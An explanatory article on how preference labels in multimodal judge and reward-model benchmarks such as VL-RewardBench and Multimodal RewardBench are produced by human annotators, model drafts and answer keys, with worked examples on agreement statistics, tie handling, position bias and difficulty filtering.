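# Human and model-generated labels in multimodal preference evaluation datasets

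## What is a preference label, and who can supply it?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text; some newer ones also produce images. Developers use VLMs to answer questions about pictures and to grade the answers. In grading, a model takes a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. To measure how well a model grades, researchers run it on a dataset of answer pairs in which one answer in each pair is already marked as preferred. This mark is called a preference label. Some labels come from people, some come from other models, and some follow from a correct answer that the dataset's makers knew beforehand.

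*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair of answers to a question about the name of the park in a photo. One answer gives no name, because none is visible. The other names the park and says the name is inscribed on the bench, but the bench has no such inscription. Human annotators preferred the answer without a name. A VLM given the same grading instructions preferred the answer with the invented inscription, although when asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the image does not show the name.

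The photo and the question together form the prompt. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A judge is a model that reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. A reward model gives each response a score for expected preference. Developers typically train one on human preference pairs and then use its scores to steer the training of another model, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes. The usual training objective, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

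P(people prefer response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the chosen responses are the likely winners. A judge that follows a written prompt can also serve as a reward model, without special training. Since anyone can build one from any VLM, most tests in this field concern prompted judges.

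The standard test result is judge accuracy:

judge accuracy = pairs on which the judge picks the chosen response / all pairs

A judge's score is the fraction of response pairs on which its verdict matches the label, so guessing gives 50%. The verdict is compared only with the label, not with the picture, so when a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in two widely used datasets and corrected them by hand before running their own tests. In one case, the question is how many tracks are visible in the snow, and the response marked as chosen reports one, although the photo clearly shows several.

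The origin of the labels matters even when few of them are wrong, because the effect of wrong labels on a judge's score depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong. A perfect judge then scores 95%. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs scores 77% if its errors are unrelated to the label errors. But if the same things that misled the labeller also mislead that judge, so that it errs on every mislabelled pair, it scores 85% because the shared errors count as correct answers.

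### People, models and known answers

A human label is a preference decided by one or more people, who may be ordinary users or specialists. The WildVision dataset gathers preferences from visitors to an online demo, while *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) recruited experts in mathematics and in each of 30 college subjects, paid at $250 an hour. People are the natural source of labels when a prompt has no reference answer, such as a request for a detailed caption or a fairy tale based on a painting. However, human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree with one another.

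A model label is a preference decided by a model. In the VLFeedback dataset, the annotator was OpenAI's GPT-4V, which used fixed templates. Model labels suit pools with too many pairs to pay people to read. They also reflect the labelling model's biases. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn of a bias towards model-written responses and particular styles.

An answer-derived label comes from a known correct answer, without anyone comparing the two responses. For short questions about images, Yasunaga and colleagues used the correct option as the chosen response and generated a wrong option as the rejected one. The same approach works when a program can check the output. In one of their coding tasks, the model must write the LaTeX source for a screenshot of an equation or table. The original source is the chosen response. A program compiles the model's attempt into an image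 and compares it with the screenshot. If the similarity is below 0.7, the attempt becomes the rejected response.

Labels derived from a known answer take little effort to produce and don't depend on taste, but they assess only whether a response matches that answer. For college-exam and mathematics questions, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from one model and paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers, and the team discarded 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed, although labels based on the answer alone would have marked all of those responses as chosen.

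A caption can also serve as the known answer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model that learns, without human preference labels, to score a caption from the web above an altered copy of it. The choice of alterations determines what the labels reward. Two versions of the model, trained on separate halves of the alterations, tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points on judging hallucinations, meaning claims about things the image does not show.

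Many datasets take their labels from more than one source. For the reasoning questions in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o proposed a preference and people reviewed it. Such a proposal is a draft label, meaning a model label that people then accept, change or discard. In Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2025), a chosen response to a reasoning question must reach the known answer, and three people must find no major error in its reasoning. Models can also shape a dataset without supplying its labels. In a difficulty filter, models judge the candidate pairs first, and their verdicts determine which pairs stay.

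### Correct, or merely preferred

A preference label can mark either the correct response or the one people liked better, and Multimodal RewardBench contains examples of both. In one pair, the prompt is a question about how many directions a car at a traffic light can take when the light turns green. The chosen answer is three, based on the arrows on a sign, and the rejected answer, two, is incorrect. In another pair, the prompt is a request for a detailed caption of a bunch of carrots. Both captions are acceptable, and the label marks the one people liked better.

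Yasunaga and colleagues separate these cases by asking each annotator whether response 1 is correct, whether response 2 is correct, and which is better. If exactly one response is correct, the pair becomes a correctness pair. If both are correct or both are incorrect, the answer to the third question becomes a preference label. Only 654 of the dataset's 5,211 pairs are preference pairs. Li and colleagues remove pairs from their general and hallucination material when both responses are correct and differ only in style. For reasoning questions, they allow two correct responses and prefer the one with more complete and logical steps.

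A correctness label can be wrong, as the example of the tracks in the snow shows, but it is harder to say what would make a preference label wrong. Someone who prefers the other carrot caption has made no mistake. At most, the label can reflect what most people in some group would choose. A judge that misses 30% of correctness pairs is getting facts wrong, but the same score on preference pairs may only mean that its choices match a minority's taste. An overall accuracy that pools both kinds of pair hides this difference.

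The kind of label also affects who can supply it. Known answers can settle which response is correct, but not which of two correct responses people prefer, as with the carrot captions. People can supply both kinds of label if they have the expertise to check the facts. Models can too, but a model's preference between two correct responses only predicts what people would like, and someone has to compare it with real human choices before relying on it.

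### Measuring agreement

When no answer key exists, the usual evidence for a label is that a second rater would have given the same one. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. For example, two raters might each choose A half the time and agree on 76% of pairs. By chance they would both choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

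The same 76% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both raters choose A on 80% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.25. Shuffling the order of the responses normally keeps the split between A and B near even. At an even split, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Authors often describe kappa in words, such as "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80, but these bands are conventions without evidence behind them. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are right, since two raters can overlook the same missing inscription.

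### Votes, ties and order

Most datasets of human labels use several raters per pair and take the majority. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain shrinks when something in the image misleads all three.

Rules for disputed pairs vary. Yasunaga and colleagues drop a pair if their three annotators give three different answers (first better, second better, about equal) or if the majority answer is "about equal". Hu and colleagues have three annotators rate each pair on a seven-point scale, then remove pairs whose ratings are widely spread, whose average is near the middle or whose vote is tied, which leaves about half of the initial pairs. For image editing, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) reports a stricter rule that keeps a pair only if all five annotators in the final check agree. Strict rules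 give cleaner labels but remove the close calls, so a judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates how it would do on an unselected sample.

Researchers need to decide how to handle ties, partly because annotators differ widely in how often they call them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of their comparisons ties. Researchers can drop ties, count each as half a win, keep "tie" as a third label or forbid it. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) reports a sensible check. Annotators first compared pairs of generated images with a tie option, and the researchers then repeated the evaluation on the same pairs with a forced choice.

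How a dataset treats ties can change its agreement figure considerably. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of generated images. When neither of two annotators called a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time on average, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68 if both choices are equally likely. With ties included as a third label, Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was 0.49. Comparing agreement between two datasets therefore requires checking how each treated ties.

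Order matters because of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response for being shown first or second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of text-only judges, describes two remedies. The more cautious one is to run the judge twice with the responses swapped, declare a winner only if the same response wins both times, and otherwise call a tie. The other needs only one run per pair, with positions assigned at random so that the bias averages out over many pairs. Hu and colleagues also run every pair in both orders, but they count the two verdicts separately. Li and colleagues run each pair five times in random order and take the majority verdict.

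A judge that always picks the first response would score 100% on a dataset where the chosen response always came first. Under the method of Hu and colleagues it scores exactly 50%, and under the cautious rule every pair is a tie. If a judge recognises the better response on 70% of pairs and goes by position on the rest, counting both verdicts separately gives it 85%, while the cautious rule gives it 70% wins and 30% ties. A single run in random order would also average 85%, but the main reason to run both orders is to record which verdicts depended on position. Human raters can also have position habits, and studies of generated images routinely randomise left and right for them.

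### What the image adds

A rater can often judge a text-only response by reading it, but a response about an image has to be checked claim by claim against the picture, which does not always settle the matter. In a pilot round for Multimodal RewardBench, some annotators marked responses down over whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the photo did not clearly show. Yasunaga and colleagues then told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Li and colleagues discarded pairs with poor or low-resolution images, and their annotators still needed about 65 seconds per pair. Of the 895 pairs they tagged with an error, 531 involved the presence or absence of an object. Hu and colleagues point out that automatic checking helps less here than in mathematics or programming, because images are hard to verify by program. A model can also often produce a verdict from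 the wording of the two responses, without using the picture.

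## How are labels made when a model drafts and people check?

People confirmed the label on each of the 1,250 pairs in VL-RewardBench as the final step, after models had written nearly all the responses, supplied many of the labels and selected the pairs worth checking. For 932 pairs on general requests and hallucinations, Li and colleagues took labels from five existing preference datasets and discarded the bad ones. The other 318 pairs, on college-level and mathematical reasoning, had no existing preference labels, so GPT-4o drafted them.

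### Where the inherited labels come from

The five source datasets are VLFeedback, WildVision, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and POVID. Their labels have little in common.

In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) left the labelling entirely to a model, GPT-4V. They gathered 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images, from everyday conversation to medical scans and attempts to provoke unsafe answers. For each instruction, at least four models from a pool of 12 wrote responses. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four responses in a single query. It scored each response on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the text matches the picture) and ethical considerations, and gave reasons. In each pair, the response with the higher average score became the chosen one, and the team discarded ties. Labelling cost about $0.004 per instruction, which the team puts at roughly 1/45 of the price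 of human annotation.

Because the scores are averaged, the chosen response can be the one that fits the picture less well. For example, a response with scores of 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, which beats a response with 3, 4 and 5. The scores may also not be independent. Helpfulness and faithfulness had nearly the same distribution, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that how helpful a response seemed influenced its faithfulness rating. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own answers. VL-RewardBench uses only a subset of 681 VLFeedback samples that people had already verified.

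WildVision's labels are user votes. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a user uploads an image, chats with two models side by side and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both bad". The models' names usually stay hidden until after the vote. Unlike a hired annotator, the voter knows what they wanted from the image, but they don't have to check the answers against it. VL-RewardBench started from 6,484 English samples.

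In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people edit responses instead of ranking them. They found that annotators struggle to rank two long descriptions when each has its own merits and mistakes. Even a clear ranking doesn't provide the right answer, such as the time shown on a clock in the image. So their annotators rewrote only the wrong segments of flawed responses from Muffin, a VLM. The corrected text is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. The dataset has about 1,400 prompts, and the responses average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

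Their argument for editing splits the difference between a chosen and a rejected response into three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ

Yₚ is what people really prefer, such as a correct description. Yₛ is a surface feature that happens to occur in the preferred responses, such as a favourite word, and Yₙ is random variation in phrasing. When two models write the two responses, all three parts are present, and a model trained on the pair can learn Yₛ or Yₙ instead of Yₚ. A correction keeps most of the wording, so the difference between the original and corrected responses is mainly Yₚ.

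Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, wanted model labels without paying for a commercial model. Freely available VLMs were poor at grading a long response in one go, so the team had them grade it claim by claim:

1. One VLM writes several responses to the same prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds. The responses therefore share a style and differ mostly in content.
2. A language model splits each response into single factual claims, leaving out opinions.
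3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20.
4. A VLM answers the question, and the claim counts as rejected if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes".
5. Of two responses, the one with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one.

People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs labelled this way, against 66.7% without the claim-by-claim step. However, the method favours responses that make fewer claims, because it counts errors rather than the share of claims that are wrong and doesn't penalise omissions. A response with one error in three claims beats a response with two errors in twenty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues limit this bias by dropping pairs with a very short chosen response, until the chosen and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average.

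POVID reverses RLHF-V's approach by starting with an answer that is supposed to be right and adding errors to it. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions and answers about images, and used the original answers as the chosen responses. GPT-4V then added plausible errors to create the rejected ones. It inserted objects that often appear with those in the picture, altered relationships between objects or changed attributes such as colour. In one example, it added fishing poles to a description of two men in a small boat. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V introduced errors into the reasoning, sometimes without changing the final answer. Nobody compared the two versions to label them, because the original answer was always the chosen one.

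POVID's chosen responses, which come from the LLaVA data, may not be right. According to Li, Xie and colleagues, the makers of that data gave ChatGPT or GPT-4 text descriptions of images and had it write the questions and answers. The model therefore wrote the responses without access to the images, and Yu, Yao and colleagues warn that data made this way inevitably contain hallucinations. In POVID, as in RLHF-V, the two responses differ mainly where someone edited them, so an existing error usually appears in both and doesn't change which is better. But a pair in which both responses are wrong is a poor test item, even when one is plainly worse.

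### Pairs that four small models get wrong

Most pairs in these datasets were too easy to test strong judges. Li and colleagues looked for pairs that several weak models all failed, because they thought a shared failure suggests that the pair itself is hard. They decided against keeping the pairs that the best model of the day failed because they expected such a set to become outdated quickly and to reflect one model's quirks.

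The difficulty filter used four VLMs of about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. Each model judged every pair three times, with the responses in random order, and the majority result was its verdict. A pair was kept only if all four verdicts contradicted the source label, which left 3,785 pairs.

A pair can fail this test because the models are wrong or because the label is. The filter cannot separate these cases, so it collects labelling errors along with hard pairs. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 source labels are wrong, and that all four models contradict the label on 80% of the mislabelled pairs, because the other response is better, and on 5% of the correctly labelled ones. The filter then keeps 400 mislabelled pairs and 475 good ones. Nearly half of the candidate pool is mislabelled, and only human checking can keep those errors out of the final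 test.

Three of the benchmark's authors, all graduate students, did the first round of checking. They discarded pairs with poor images, pairs in which the rejected response was the better one, pairs in which both responses were incorrect, and pairs in which both were correct and differed only in style. They also discarded questions that needed expertise beyond graduate level.

They then tagged the type of error in the remaining pairs, and two more authors reviewed those pairs. The group settled disagreements by discussion. At the end, 932 of the 3,785 pairs were left, about one in four. At the reported pace of 65 seconds per pair, one person would need about 68 hours to go through all 3,785 pairs once.

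Checkers could veto a label but not reverse it. If they judged the rejected response better, they removed the pair instead of swapping its labels. Every label in this part of VL-RewardBench therefore came from GPT-4V, a WildVision user, an RLHF-V annotator, an RLAIF-V labelling model or POVID's recipe, and human checkers then confirmed it. These labels worked much like drafts because the checkers began by examining them.

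### Reasoning questions with a drafted verdict

For reasoning, Li and colleagues turned to 1,568 questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and 1,546 from MathVerse, which covers mathematics problems with diagrams. Both come with correct answers but no pairs of responses. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses. To keep judges from simply picking the longer text, the team paired two responses only if their word counts l₁ and l₂ were close:

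|l₁ − l₂| / min(l₁, l₂) < 0.1

A response of 100 words could be paired with one of 109 words, but not one of 110. This matching produced 1,204 candidate pairs. GPT-4o then analysed each pair and wrote a draft label with supporting reasons.

Three authors reviewed the drafts against the known answers. If both responses were wrong, they discarded the pair. If only one was right, it became the chosen response, whatever GPT-4o had proposed. If both were right, they chose the better-reasoned one. Two more authors made a final pass, and 318 pairs remained.

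GPT-4o's draft carries much more weight when both answers are right than when only one is. If only one is right, a checker can ignore GPT-4o's opinion and look up the solution. If both are right, the solution can't settle the choice, so the checker has to decide which chain of reasoning is better, with a fluent argument for one side already available. GPT-4o may also have written one of the two responses.

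| Part of VL-RewardBench | Who wrote the responses | Who gave or drafted the label | Who selected the pairs | Who confirmed the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From VLFeedback | 12 VLMs, including GPT-4V | GPT-4V, by average score | Four small VLMs | Three authors, then two more |
| From WildVision | The models on the site | Users, by vote | Four small VLMs | Three authors, then two more |
| From RLHF-V | Muffin (rejected); people correcting Muffin (chosen) | The people who made the corrections | Four small VLMs | Three authors, then two more |
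| From RLAIF-V | The VLM in training | An open VLM, claim by claim | Four small VLMs | Three authors, then two more |
| From POVID | ChatGPT or GPT-4, from text descriptions (chosen); GPT-4V, adding errors (rejected) | Nobody; the label follows from the added errors | Four small VLMs | Three authors, then two more |
| Reasoning questions | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, with reasons | A limit on length difference | Three authors with the known answer, then two more |

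### How a draft sways the person who checks it

The most useful evidence comes from text tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York with themes from a fixed list. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlights already on the form.

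Without suggestions, the human majority and GPT-4 overlapped on 40% of tags. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were presented. Telling people that the tags came from AI did not remove the effect. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how good the suggestions were.

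A test set can favour a model if its annotators saw that model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues next scored GPT-4's tags against the unaided human labels and then against the labels of people who had seen those tags. GPT-4's average F1, a measure of match on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were the same in both cases. The annotators also agreed with one another more often when they saw the suggestions. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when unaided and on 38% when the tags were already highlighted. High agreement among people who have read the same draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft was right.

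Expertise does not seem to prevent a model's suggestions from influencing annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels overlapped with a model's by 43.9% when they worked alone and by 71.5% after they saw its suggestions. An older study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), is more reassuring. Students classifying opinions in posts accepted about 70% of suggestions from beginning to end, kept correcting errors, and did not grow more trusting with time. However, the steady acceptance rate does not show how many of the suggested labels they would have chosen on their own.

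More overlap can also be good, if the model is right and the annotators had missed something. A study needs correct answers to tell whether the overlap is good or bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had correct answers for deciding whether an AI-written sentence is factually accurate, a task similar to checking a VLM's response. They focused on 280 sentences where their fact-checking model was unsure and showed different groups different parts of its output.

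People who saw the model's reasoning, evidence and verdicts were right about 85% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only an overall verdict caused no significant drop in accuracy, so the accompanying argument or confidence score seems to cause much of the harm. Search results and quotations without a verdict were the only display that helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

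Model drafts stopped helping once raters had more practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate overall.

Another option is to show people more than one candidate answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people a model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had right. On questions it had wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the two candidates did not mislead people but did little to help them catch the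 model's mistakes.

Unlike most of these annotators, VL-RewardBench's checkers were researchers who knew the material, had a stake in the result and could consult the right answer. A draft probably did not lead many of them to approve a wrong solution over a right one. It is more likely to have swayed them on pairs with two correct solutions, where the choice is a matter of judgement and GPT-4o's draft included reasons. GPT-4o later scored highest of all the judges tested on the reasoning pairs, which may reflect skill, labels biased in its favour, or both. Hiding the draft on a random share of the pairs and comparing the resulting labels would show how much the draft affects them, though this would require some extra checking.

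### What later datasets changed

Newer video datasets, where checking a response takes even longer, still use models but give them a smaller role in deciding the preference. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses models mainly to choose questions. For most question types with a known answer, the team removes any question that a strong model answers correctly without the video, then any that a smaller VLM answers correctly with it. Because this filtering happens before the response pairs exist, it cannot favour pairs whose labels are wrong, as a filter on judges' verdicts can. It may still favour questions with a faulty answer key.

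VideoRewardBench labels its 1,563 pairs differently depending on the task. For long descriptions, three people vote for the better response and rate how strongly they prefer it. When a prompt has several usable pairs, the team drops the one with the strongest average preference, using the human ratings to filter out easy cases. For short questions, the known answer determines the label, with no human vote. For knowledge and reasoning, a known answer separates right responses from wrong ones, and three people read the reasoning behind the right one. The team removes the pair if any of them reports a critical flaw.

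The safety part comes closest to having a model draft labels and people check them. Six models respond to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, and an automatic safety metric sorts the responses by whether the model complied. The team pairs a response that complied with one that did not, matching their lengths as closely as possible. Three people then vote on the pair, and the team keeps it only if the vote agrees with the metric.

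Keeping only the pairs on which the metric and the human vote agree works well if people reach their verdicts independently. Suppose the metric and the vote are each wrong on 10% of pairs and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 82% of pairs and are both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. If people instead review the metric's verdict and let half of its errors through, roughly 5% of the labels are wrong. However, requiring agreement discards every pair on which people are right and the metric is wrong, and those pairs would be good tests for a judge that makes the same errors as the metric.

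*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest revision of VL-RewardBench's method, and its team includes two of VL-RewardBench's lead authors. It presents VURB, a set of 2,100 pairs of long, reasoned responses to questions about videos. Five VLMs write the responses, and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, checks whether each final answer matches the known one. A correct response becomes the chosen one and an incorrect response the rejected one, so no model drafts a preference. Qwen3-4B has to compare two answers rather than weigh two arguments, which makes its mistakes rarer and easier to spot.

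People then check whether the reasoning in each response supports its conclusion, which the answer match cannot do. Three annotators read all the responses, and a pair is discarded if any one of them has a doubt. This reduced the set from 2,450 pairs to 2,100, a loss of 14%, whereas VL-RewardBench lost 74% of its reasoning candidates after drafting. The two percentages do not directly measure label quality, because VURB had already removed questions that all models got right or all got wrong. Wei and colleagues also relaxed the limit on length difference from 10% to 25%, for responses that now average more than 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words).

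VURB never pairs two correct responses, so it cannot test whether a judge recognises the better of two sound explanations. VL-RewardBench includes such pairs, but their draft labels are the hardest to verify.

The same team labeled its training set of 35,000 video preference pairs without people. It used the same answer match, but had a larger VLM check whether the reasoning and conclusion fit together. *Omni-Reward* (2025) similarly uses several models to verify the GPT-4o-generated instructions in its training data, to reduce the errors and biases of relying on GPT-4o alone. A second model can catch mistakes peculiar to the first, but is much less likely to catch mistakes that both would make.

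## How are labels made when people decide, and where do models still enter?

A comparison table in *Omni-Reward* lists the labellers of VL-RewardBench as "GPT+Human" and those of Multimodal RewardBench as "Human". But people judged responses for only 2,421 of Multimodal RewardBench's 5,211 pairs, or 46%, and compared both responses in only 1,277. The other labels follow from known answers.

No model picks the winner in Multimodal RewardBench or the other datasets described below. Models still write the long responses, and in some cases they also write prompts or determine which pairs reach the annotators.

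### Three people, two answers

The 1,277 pairs that people compared cover general requests and detailed captions. For each prompt, Yasunaga and colleagues had two VLMs each write a response, picking them at random from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B, Molmo and Aria. The team later tested all six as judges, and each had written one of the two responses in roughly a third of these pairs.

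Three annotators judge whether each response is correct and which one is better. The team takes a separate majority vote on the correctness of each response, so the combined labels can differ from what most annotators chose. Suppose one annotator calls both responses correct, another calls both incorrect, and the third calls only response 1 correct. Response 1 then has two votes for "correct" and response 2 has two for "incorrect", which makes them a correctness pair even though only the third annotator gave those labels. The vote on which response is better offers some protection, because the team drops pairs without a clear winner.

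Annotators counted only major errors and omissions when labeling responses "correct" or "incorrect", so a "correct" response can still contain small mistakes. A major error can be a misreading of the image, a clear flaw in the reasoning or a wrong fact. A true response can be "incorrect" if it leaves out too much, such as "this is a photo of a person" when the task asks for a detailed caption.

The instructions written after the pilot rounds made annotators more consistent, and the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The labels also came to reflect the instructions' convention for weighing omissions. The judges used a general template from an earlier text benchmark, so a judge could lose points simply because it weighed omissions differently.

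### Experts check one answer

For 1,144 pairs on college subjects and mathematics, experts read only one of the two responses. Both responses came from the same model, so a judge cannot use differences in style between models as a clue. Yasunaga and colleagues first dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten sampled responses were right or all ten were wrong. The expert check then removed 40% of the remaining samples, leaving about 48 of every 100 questions.

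The experts could accept or veto the chosen response, but the rejected response got its label from its wrong final answer alone, which is usually enough. The expert check probably also catches some faulty answer keys, because a response that matches a wrong key is likely to contain a mistake. However, the label doesn't distinguish a rejected solution with one slip in the last line from one that makes no sense from the start.

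Hu and colleagues took this approach further in Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), which has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. One task is reasoning about images, where a response may include sketches or marked-up pictures as well as text. Three people read each response on its own and judge whether its reasoning is sound, before the team pairs the responses. The chosen response in each pair has the right answer and reasoning that all three people judged sound.

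In 676 pairs, the rejected response has a wrong answer. In the other 324, it has the right answer, but all three annotators found a major error in the reasoning. Yasunaga and colleagues had discarded such responses. These responses are useful test items because a judge that checks only the final answer can't distinguish them from the chosen ones.

Requiring all three annotators to agree gives much cleaner labels than a majority vote if their errors are independent. If each annotator overlooks a major error 20% of the time, a majority overlooks it about 10% of the time, and all three overlook it less than 1% of the time. However, the team has to discard every response on which the annotators disagree, including some with real but subtle flaws.

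The labels for these reasoning pairs show which response is sound, not which one people like better, because nobody compared the two responses. Hu and colleagues suggest that judges may find this task hard partly because people value different amounts of detail in an explanation. That seems unlikely to explain much, since missing detail could affect a label only if annotators saw it as a major flaw.

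### Labels from an answer key

The remaining 2,790 pairs in Multimodal RewardBench need no new human judgement. They consist of 1,200 short questions about images, 582 coding tasks and 1,008 safety questions. Of the coding tasks, 282 involve Python code for charts, and their source dataset already contained both correct and incorrect programs.

A "known answer" in the safety labels can itself be someone's judgement. In 508 pairs, the prompt contains a picture of a person and a question that appearance can't settle, such as whether the person is rich or poor. The chosen response is always "unclear". This rule is sensible, but it lets a judge score 100% on these pairs by always picking "unclear", without looking at the picture.

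Another 500 pairs come from Hateful Memes, a collection of memes already labeled as hateful or not. Yasunaga and colleagues used these labels as the answers to the question "Is this meme mean?" Reasonable people can disagree about some memes, but each pair has only one answer marked as correct.

The public version of Multimodal RewardBench leaves out these 500 pairs because the licence for Hateful Memes is restrictive. That leaves 4,711 pairs and raises from 46% to 51% the share in which people judged a response. It also raises the scores, because model judges did badly on the memes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy of 72.0% on the full dataset works out at about 73.2% without them. Comparing a score from the original paper with one from the public version therefore slightly favours the model tested on the public version.

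### Models choose the pairs that people compare

MMRB2's other three tasks are creating an image from a text prompt, editing an image, and producing a mixture of text and images, such as an illustrated story. These tasks have no answer key, so people compare the results. Models do more of the preparation here than in the first Multimodal RewardBench, because they wrote some of the prompts as well as the responses. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for 114 editing pairs that involve placing a lot of text in an image.

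Hu and colleagues also used models to remove the easy pairs. Nine judges compared each pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts, and the team dropped any pair for which at least 90% of the verdicts favoured the same response. The judges were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The 90% rule removes a pair only if at least 17 of the 18 verdicts agree. A judge that always picks the first response gives each response one of its two verdicts. The favourite can still reach 17 with one such judge, but with two it gets at most 16 and the pair stays, even if the other seven judges choose the favourite both times. Since the panel includes models as small as Gemma 3 4B, the filter probably removes fewer easy pairs than a panel of nine strong judges would.

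This filter, like the question filter in VideoRewardBench, runs before any labels exist, so it can't favour mislabelled pairs. But it removes pairs on which the models agree and people would have chosen differently.

Three professional annotators then rate each remaining pair without knowing which model produced which response. They first score each response from 0 to 3 on several criteria, including how well it follows the prompt and whether the image has visible defects. For editing, they also score how well the result uses the original image. They then explain their ratings, give an overall preference and explain that too, which makes it harder to choose a winner at a glance.

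Hu and colleagues describe a seven-point scale for overall preference, but the form they show has six options, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better", with two "unsure" options in the middle. The cut-offs also fit six points. A rating of 1 or 2 is a vote for B, 3 or 4 is a tie, and 5 or above is a vote for A. On a seven-point scale, three ratings would count as votes for A and only two as votes for B.

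The team drops a pair if any of three conditions holds:

- The highest and lowest ratings are more than 4 points apart.
- The average rating is between 3 and 4.
- The majority vote is a tie.

The following invented ratings show how the rules work.

| Three ratings | Difference between highest and lowest | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2 | 4 | 4.67 | Stays, with A as the chosen response |
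| 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 4.33 | Dropped, because the ratings are too far apart |
| 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 3.67 | Dropped, because the average is near the middle |
| 5, 4, 4 | 1 | 4.33 | Dropped, because two of the three votes are ties |

A pair can therefore stay even if one of the three annotators prefers the other response. The rules reduced about 5,900 rated pairs to 3,000.

The company that supplied the annotators also ran its own checks. Software flagged disagreements, and reviewers examined them and corrected ratings where they thought it necessary. The three ratings are therefore not fully independent, and the reported agreement of 95.6% was measured after these corrections and the removal of disputed pairs.

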